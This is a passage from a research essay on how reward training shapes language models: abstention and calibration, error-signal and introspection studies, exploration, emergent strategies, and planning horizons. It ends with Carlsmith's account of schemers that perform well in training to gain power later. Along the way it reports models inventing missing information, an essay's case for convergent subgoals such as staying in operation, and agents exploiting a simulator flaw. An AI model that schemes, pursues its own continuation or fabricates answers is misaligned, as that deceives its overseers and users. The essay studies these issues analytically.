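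Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on the maths and science questions, where their training had improved their accuracy on answerable problems. They often invented the missing information. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 512, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A similar test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

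Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that another model had written, so this comparison tests reward training only indirectly. Tülu 3 is a more direct test, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Imitating good answers and then training on preferences between answers improved abstention in most kinds of question, but the final stage, in which the model was rewarded for verifiably correct answers, reduced it. For questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during imitation, so reward was not the only cause.

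Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers makes models worse at handling questions that don't have one. The choice of training problems may also matter. If every training problem has an answer, assuming there is always an answer works well, and abstaining never earns a reward. The ability to abstain doesn't disappear, though. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question) described the situations that call for abstaining.

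The reasoning models also expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly finds that such models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and paid it

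$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as $2pq - q^2$, which is highest when $q = p$. A model that is right half the time earns nothing on average by claiming certainty and 0.25 by stating 50 per cent.

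When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by finding answers more likely to be right. Not every penalty for bad forecasts has this property. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, another common penalty, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 at best. The model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0.

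They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that each require two facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared their reward, called RLCR, with the usual reward for correct answers alone. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so zero is best. The last two columns show average results across six datasets on other subjects.

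| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, then asked to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

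The correctness reward cut calibration error on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37, but probably only because more of the answers were right. The 0.37 is exactly the share of answers that were wrong, which is the score a model would get by claiming to be certain of everything. The same holds on the other datasets, where 46.1 per cent of answers were wrong. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

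Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than rewarding it for accurate confidence, as RLCR does. RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly, but the trained model's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still high, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Later papers report the same problem but agree less on whether fixing it reduces accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence (2026)*, training Qwen3-8B for correct answers alone raised its average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. The paper also reports that existing methods for improving calibration reduced accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence (2026)* also concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward. Its method adjusts a direct readout of the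 model's confidence instead of rewarding the confidence the model writes down, which makes training less noisy. It reports that both accuracy and calibration improved on maths and code. *RL-ARC (2026)* keeps the written confidence but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

These studies are good evidence that a correctness reward makes a model's stated confidence less reliable, but weaker evidence about what the model represents internally. On maths problems, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model was no better than chance at identifying its right answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a simple probe of the same model's activations ranked them correctly about 65 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contained some information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

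### An error signal, its use and its report

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied this gap by putting 7,227 trivia questions to the model Gemma 3 27B. The model gave an answer and its confidence, then saw its answer and judged whether it was correct, then answered again. It always gave its most probable answer, so any improvement on the second attempt had to come from re-evaluating the first rather than from chance variation in sampling.

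Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it rejected, compared with 27 per cent of the wrong answers it accepted. The new answers were not always right, and overall accuracy rose only from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

The researchers then read the model's activations at the line break right after its answer, which the model processed before the request to judge that answer appeared. A probe could use these activations to predict which wrong answers the model would reject. Given one rejected answer and one accepted answer, it ranked them correctly about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the best prediction from the model's outputs. This figure measures how well the probe predicts the model's later verdict, which is often mistaken, not the share of its errors that the model can detect.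 Kumaran and colleagues also corrupted the information about the answer and found that restoring the activations at the line break restored the model's error detection, so these activations seem to affect the verdict.

Error detection of this quality would help little on the 100-step task. Out of 10,000 steps that are 99 per cent reliable, 100 are wrong. A model with Gemma's rates would flag 32 of those, along with 198 of the 9,900 correct steps, so about six in seven flags would be false. Rechecking the flagged steps would have to leave correct ones unchanged nearly every time to do more good than harm. The rates might be better on such a task, since trivia questions offer no working to check.

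Other researchers have tested whether models can detect changes to their internal states. They find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the model's activations while it works, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)*, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the change and named the concept, such as text in capitals. The paper warns that the model may have made up the rest of its description of the experience.

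In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the change, which weakened in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. It was still poor at identifying the concept. Its reports carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted, compared with the 3.2 or so needed for perfect identification.

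*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* traces part of the cause to features in the model's early layers. An inserted concept activates these features, and they suppress later ones that otherwise make the model answer "No". Detection improved substantially when the researchers removed the internal directions involved in refusing requests, which suggests that some of a model's training teaches it to deny detecting anything by default. The paper calls the test highly artificial, and an inserted concept is quite unlike losing track of a proof. But the results make it risky to assume that a model has detected nothing because it says so.

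No study described here measures the internal error signal before and after reward training on the same model. That comparison would show whether reward for correct answers strengthens the signal even while the model's stated confidence becomes less reliable. The written self-correction of models like DeepSeek-R1 isn't enough to establish this, because a model might write "wait, let me check" at regular intervals whether or not it had detected an error.

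### Planning to plan better

Checking, looking things up and changing method all improve later decisions. *P₂B*, an essay named for "Plan to P₂B Better", argues that making better decisions later helps with almost any goal. An agent can improve its information and methods, get better options, or create more planners that share its goal. The essay treats the familiar convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, as special cases. In one of its examples, someone walking through a building looks up from their phone and sees where the door handle is, which lets them plan better a moment later.

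The essay uses "planning" very broadly. It includes acting on a plan, and it counts a bag of heuristics as a planner if it behaves enough like one. A commenter on the essay objected that a perfect policy could be a fixed table, which couldn't get any better at planning but would still tend to stay alive and gather resources. Another replied that anything that acts like a planner counts as one under the essay's definition. That reply answers the objection but makes the claim close to true by definition, as the essay partly concedes. The narrower claim that better information and methods help with most goals is enough here and is hard to dispute.

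An agent that always improved its planning would never act. According to the essay, a planner should avoid this by taking actions that lead directly to its goal whenever they are available. Russell and Wefald's more precise rule is to stop planning when the next improvement would take more time than it is worth.

Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of the time, each round of improvement halves its failure rate, and each round costs 0.03. The first three rounds gain 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The fourth would gain only 0.025, so the agent should stop after three. If the improvement also helps with later tasks of the same kind, more rounds are worthwhile:

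| Tasks that benefit | Rounds worth paying for |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13 |

Each round has half as much failure left to remove as the one before, so a thousand times as many tasks justify only ten more rounds. During training, only tasks within the same episode count, just as a spare key was worth nothing in DoorKey.

The recursion is stronger if better planning also makes the next improvement easier. If each round took only 40 per cent as much effort as the one before, the effort would fall faster than the gains, and every further round would be worthwhile. But the agent can't score more than 1, and after three rounds it fails only 5 per cent of the time, so all later rounds together could add at most 0.05 to its score on a single task. A task with no maximum score, such as making as much money as possible, has no such limit, and the improvements stop only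 when they become too small or take too much effort.

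## Does reward training produce new strategies or strengthen existing ones?

Reward cannot strengthen checking, or any other method, if the model never tries it. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

Suppose a language model has a method that solves a certain kind of problem, but uses it in one attempt out of 1,000, and all its other attempts fail. If training samples 16 attempts at one of these problems, the chance that at least one uses the method is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63 per cent.

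When all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the group's average, so the rewards give GRPO no learning signal. When one succeeds, the update is large because GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. A lone success gets nearly four times the weight that each success would get if eight of the 16 had succeeded.

Whether 1.6 per cent is enough depends on how many problems the method helps with. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A method that works on every question and appears once in 1,000 attempts would turn up in roughly every other step. But the run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 attempts. An equally rare method that works on only one question would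 have had a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing during the run.

Training draws so many attempts that a developer who samples a model beforehand can miss methods that appear during training. A method used once in 10,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. In DeepSeek's run, it would appear about 530 times even if training never made it more common.

### One answer or a thousand

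Researchers use pass@k to measure the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Success rate before training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% |
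| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Now suppose training raises all three rates to 90 per cent. Anyone who samples one answer before training and one after will think the model has learned a new method in every row. Anyone who samples 1,000 answers each time will think training strengthened an existing method in the first row, but will still think the method in the last row is new. The rows differ only in how rare the method was before training.

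A rare method may also consist of common steps. If a solution needs six steps and the model takes each one time in ten, it completes the solution once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems might raise the chance of each step to 90 per cent, and the model would then complete all six 53 per cent of the time. Before training, it already took each step some of the time but almost never completed the full sequence. Much of the disagreement about whether reward produces new strategies is about whether such a sequence counts as new.

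### Ramps, boxes and corner openings

The clearest cases of invention come from games where the network starts with random weights and has no human play to imitate. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. Each game had 240 steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders' team earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team got a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

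At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. Then each team found ways to beat the other's latest strategy:

| Team | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the wall of the fort | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
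| Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the third strategy in the table to be the last. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too.

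The reward made these strategies easier to find than the key in DoorKey. Hiders who stay out of sight for 100 of the 144 scored steps earn 100 − 44 = 56 points, and one more hidden step adds 2. Even a poor fort that blocks the view for a few seconds therefore adds points, and training can improve it gradually. The opponents also kept changing the task. Once hiders built forts, seekers could gain by carrying ramps to them and climbing in, which gave hiders a reason to lock the ramps.

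The process still needed a huge amount of practice and a varied environment. The standard training run took 132 million games to reach the locked ramps, and training that used much less data for each update never converged. With less variation in the layouts, agents found fewer strategies, and sometimes cruder ones, such as carrying boxes around as shields. Baker and colleagues think these rules probably allow no strategies beyond the ones the agents found. When tested on five other tasks with the same objects, the trained agents did slightly better than the comparison networks on three. Baker and colleagues attribute this more to reused perception and memory than to reused skills.

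In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. It was given only the rules and began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later came to favor variations that no professional was known to have played. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

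Every finished game of Go has a winner, so even two random players produce a reward to learn from. An opponent of equal strength keeps the task from becoming too easy or too hard. AlphaGo Zero also had an engineered aid to exploration, a tree search that ran 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. The search gives each move a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. An untried move with a probability of 2 per cent gets twice the bonus of a 50 per cent move that the search has tried 49 times. If the unlikely move turns out well, the search tries it more often, and training then adjusts the network's probabilities to match the search's choices.

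This search was important to the final strength. A larger version trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network without search was rated 3,055. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that learning from wins and losses can go beyond human knowledge when a planner built by engineers does much of the exploring. The hide-and-seek experiment shows that trial and error can find new strategies without such a planner, though in a much simpler world.

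### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

A language model writing a proof has no opponent to raise the difficulty gradually, and the number of possible solutions is enormous. But the model has already learned from a vast amount of human reasoning, and the question is how much reward training adds to that.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a text-predicting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the right places, but not on the content of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent.

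*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's solutions grew longer during training and that it increasingly reflected on its work and explored alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In the paper's example, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again from the beginning. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed for itself once it had the right incentive.

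*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested that claim by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 maths questions. Before any training on reward, the model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and offered to verify the problem. This is strong evidence that reward training did not create the habit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

DeepSeek-V3-Base may also have learned the habit from other AI systems. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages they collected may have included text written by OpenAI's or others' models. If reward training had taught some of those models to reason, the "base" model would already contain some effects of that training.

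### Tracing one word

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked how often many openly released models wrote the word "wait" during training. They looked at 18 training runs that applied reward directly to a base model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 runs, the models still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens.

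| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward | 16.9% → 76.0% | Under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reward | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating written reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
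| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | Reward, from a base that writes "wait" | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The third row is the exception. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model's training data included reasoning of this kind, although the same method had little effect on the use of the word in a larger model from the same family.

Some of the gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look. The base model in the first row scored badly partly because of the prompt format, so some of its improvement probably came from learning how to present an answer. Still, the results show that models can get much better at maths through reward without writing "wait". No similar phrase, such as "hold on" or "let me check", took its place in these runs.

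The developers of OLMo-3 released copies of the model from each stage of training, which makes it possible to trace where the word came from. It was almost absent after the first stage, which used general text. In a later stage that included written reasoning, it appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens. Reward training then raised its frequency to a peak of 17 per 1,000. A different method of reward training, applied to the same base model, did not produce a comparable increase.

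Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" and similar words signal a real mistake. They gave a model the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic mistake inserted, then checked whether such a word appeared within the next two sentences. After OLMo-3's reward training, these words distinguished the faulty copy from the correct one better than before, although they also appeared more often when nothing was wrong. So reward training strengthened the link between real errors and a habit the model had picked up from its training data. This is closer to learning when to check than a simple rise in frequency would be, though the test covers only what the model writes, not what happens inside it.

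### Habits that make training work

If reward mostly amplifies what a model already does, the habits it starts with should affect how much training can improve it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They looked for four habits. To illustrate them, suppose the numbers are 3, 4 and 25 and the target is 71.

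- Verification means working out 25 × 3 − 4 and checking that it equals 71.
- Backtracking means trying 25 + 3, seeing that it leads nowhere, and returning to the start.
- Subgoal setting means first looking for a way to make 75, because 75 − 4 is 71.
- Backward chaining means starting from 71 and asking which number could come just before it.

The researchers gave the same reward training to a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The Qwen model improved far more, and it had shown more of these habits beforehand. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers then tested the effect of the habits by training the Llama model on a few examples that contained them before the reward training. It then improved about as much as the Qwen model. Examples that contained the habits but had wrong final answers worked nearly as well, so the model was not simply copying correct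 solutions.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits help cause the improvement. The experiment supports this for Countdown, where verification and backtracking helped most. They leave open which habits would matter in coding, games or creative writing. As the wider argument predicts, reward strengthened habits that resemble planning and self-monitoring because they raised the score. But on this task, it did so reliably only after something other than reward had supplied those habits.

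### When training narrows what a model can do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case that reward training strengthens existing strategies in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their reward-trained versions on maths, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

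In one training run on 2,000 maths problems, the share solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A toy case shows how both can happen. Suppose method A solves 70 of 100 problems and method B solves the other 30. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it uses A in 90 per cent of attempts and B in the rest. A single attempt succeeds 66 per cent of the time, and 256 attempts at each problem solve practically all of them. Training for reward increases the use of A, because A works more often. Once the model uses A in 99.9 per cent of attempts, a single attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but 256 attempts at each problem solve only about 77 of them, because the model so rarely tries B.

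Yue and colleagues considered whether the base models were only guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to AIME problems it rarely solved. They could judge six of these problems, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. The same pattern appeared in coding tests, which are almost impossible to pass by luck.

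Two further checks are less convincing. The researchers found that the base model could also solve nearly every AIME problem the trained model solved, but two models may solve the same problem differently. They also found that the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. This test used only two problems, and its measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in a solution. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token that the base model would choose once in 1,000 times raises perplexity by only about 0.7 per cent, so the test could easily miss a rare and important idea.

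Unlike the reward-trained models, a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the reward methods they tested did not. They accept that even random typing would find a solution given enough attempts, but they claim that the base models succeeded within about 1,000, which is a practical number.

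The trained models also fell well short of what their base models could do with many attempts. Across six training methods, the trained model's success rate in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's in 256 attempts. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly but did not change the overall result. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change it.

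### Longer training and combined skills

In 2025, researchers at Nvidia tested this with ProRL, a method for prolonged training on reward. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths tests, where the starting model was already good, extra attempts helped the trained model less than the starting one, as Yue and colleagues had found.

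These results are compatible because some tasks leave more room than others to discover new strategies. A method that never appears when the starting model is tested may also be rare rather than missing. If the model uses a method once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 77 per cent chance that it won't appear in 256 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by controlling what their model knew. They invented functions that change a string of letters and first taught the model each function separately. They then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to handle longer chains than any in its reward training. Training it to imitate solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task, provided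 the model already knew that task's basic operations.

This is the best evidence here that reward can teach a language model a new method. The method is a general way to combine known parts, much like the six steps that training made reliable in the earlier example. Because the functions were artificial, the researchers could be fairly sure that the combinations were new to the model. But using artificial functions also makes it hard to judge how often this happens in ordinary training, where nobody knows which parts a model has already mastered.

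More recent methods try to make rare solutions common enough for training to reinforce. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a second model writes the first part of a solution and the model in training finishes it. If the second model supplies three of the six steps in the earlier example, the chance of success rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. When the completed solution earns a reward, training can make such solutions more likely. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes methods that supply known solutions when every attempt has failed, and criticises them as expensive and hard to scale.

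*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) argues that a model may fail to explore because it keeps using its limited attempts on the wrong strategy, although it is capable of a better one. Its method divides the attempts among different strategies for each problem, then trains the model to use the successful ones without being told to. In the toy case with methods A and B, this would keep B in use for the 30 problems that need it. The paper reports better performance and broader exploration, but only for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights.

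These methods make it harder to tell where a strategy came from. If a second model or a person supplies the beginning of a solution, reward can make the trained model use that solution more often, but the model did not find it alone. A developer who wants to know whether reward produced a new strategy needs a record of where each part of the solution came from.

### New mathematics

A model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist, but new mathematical results may not settle whether reward training produces new strategies or strengthens existing ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

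Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The release contained 17 million lines of code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and produced the same file, which passed several checking programs written by different groups in different languages. Two of those programs have been formally proven not to accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of set theory.

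unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports a separate check by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also include the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every wider version of it. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay is a matter of procedure and understanding, and is no sign that the check failed.

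The check shows that the theorem is true, but not how much of the proof came from Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major part, and he says that Claude moved ahead of him near the end. One number theorist wrote that the argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". If he is right, the proof may largely combine known methods on a scale that no person had managed. It would then resemble Yuan and colleagues' combined functions, but it is far too early to be sure, because mathematicians have only begun to explain the proof's new ideas.

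Other recent results involve less human guidance or less checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 results, almost all from a simple prompt to a model. They included two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's theorem shows that the statement is true, but not that OpenAI's proofs are sound. A month earlier, according to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*, the company claimed to have solved another problem with a million-dollar prize, but its own announcement is not an independent check.

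In July 2026, Alpöge used another Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so other mathematicians can check it by calculation. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the result did not change his view of what AI can do. There are many formulas to try, and machines can try more of them than people can, so the counterexample is weaker evidence of a new strategy than a long proof would be, unless the model had a new way of choosing which formulas to try.

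None of these results shows that reward produced the ability behind it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude. Even if we knew the version, we could not tell what the model learned from mathematical papers and what it learned through reward. People can also give a model hints, extra attempts and feedback from a proof checker, all of which may lead to a discovery without changing its weights. To show that reward produced the ability, a developer would need the same before-and-after comparison as for Claude's rhymes, but on an open problem and with equal tools, guidance and numbers of attempts.

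## What determines how far ahead a trained model plans?

The key idea in a long proof may come thousands of words before the end, where a checker gives the reward. How much credit the idea gets depends on how far back training carries that reward, which is one of three time spans that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a developer trains a model to run a simulated shop. Each episode lasts 100 days, and each day's profit is that day's reward. The reward horizon is how long after an action rewards still count towards it, here the rest of the 100 days. The planning horizon is how far ahead the model predicts consequences when choosing an action. The goal horizon is how far ahead a predicted result can be and still affect that choice.

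A model that orders flour whenever fewer than ten bags are left may keep the shop stocked for all 100 days without predicting anything. Now imagine that on day 100 someone offers 50 for the shop's shelves, and the shop can't open on day 101 without them. A model that predicts the closure and sells anyway has a planning horizon longer than its goal horizon. A model that refuses because it predicts the closure gives up 50 points of reward, so its goal horizon is longer than the reward horizon. (It might also refuse out of a habit of never selling shelves. To find out, an experimenter could tell it that the shop is about to close for good.)

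### Counting later rewards for less

Many training methods discount later rewards. They multiply the reward one step ahead by a number $\gamma$, the reward two steps ahead by $\gamma^2$, and so on, so that an action's total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the steps go on for ever, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the effective horizon.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
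|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that loses 1 point now has to gain more than 152 points if the gain comes 500 steps later. At 0.999 it has to gain only about 1.65. The effective horizon at 0.99 is 100 steps, but those steps carry only 63 per cent of the total weight, so later rewards still count. The horizon is measured in steps, so the time it covers depends on how long a step is. A hundred steps is under a minute if a step is a keystroke, and more than three months if it is a day in the shop.

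A fixed end makes long-term investments less worthwhile as it approaches, but a discount does not. For example, refitting the shop might cost 1,000 and add 15 to each later day's profit. If the shop never closes and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the extra profit is worth 1,485 on whatever day the model refits, so refitting is always worthwhile. With no discount but a fixed end on day 100, it is worthwhile only up to day 33. Because discounting starts again from each decision, training can produce a model that keeps a shop in good repair for years, even though each decision gets little credit for profits more than a few hundred days later.

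### Where training stops counting

Developers often use "episode" for any natural-looking unit, such as one game or one conversation. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. He contrasts it with the incentivised episode, the period after an action in which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the action's results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, results after 1 July can't affect the weights, so the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months and may be much shorter.

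Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent, each day, either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Over ten days, always giving earns 90 points, compared with 10 for always taking. But taking adds 1 to the current day's reward whatever happened the day before, so a basic policy gradient method that treats each day as an episode learns to take.

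Agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, sometimes learned to give, even though the training settings ignored the next day's reward. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take and two gave almost 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. An agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, so its estimate for giving can include those points.

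Selection between models can also lengthen the reward horizon. If a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, an agent is more likely to be kept if it sacrifices earlier games to prepare for the last one. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. Even a language model that predicts one word at a time has a reward horizon longer than one word, because training also adjusts its processing of each word to help it predict later ones.

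When the reward horizon really ends on day 100, training gives the model no direct incentive to pursue anything later, but it doesn't necessarily remove a longer goal. In the earlier toy case, training changed a habit in proportion to $A - B$, the difference in reward between having the habit and not having it. If no decision in training requires a choice between profit by day 100 and profit afterward, "make as much profit as possible by day 100" and "make as much profit as possible" earn the same reward, so $A - B$ is zero. If one episode in 100 includes the offer for the shelves, the longer goal earns half a point less per episode on average, and training only weakly discourages it.

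Carlsmith uses evolution as an example of a process that produced goals with a longer time horizon than the process itself has run. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence what happens a trillion years from now.

### Two routes to a goal beyond the episode

Carlsmith examines how likely training is to produce schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, and he describes two ways a model could get one.

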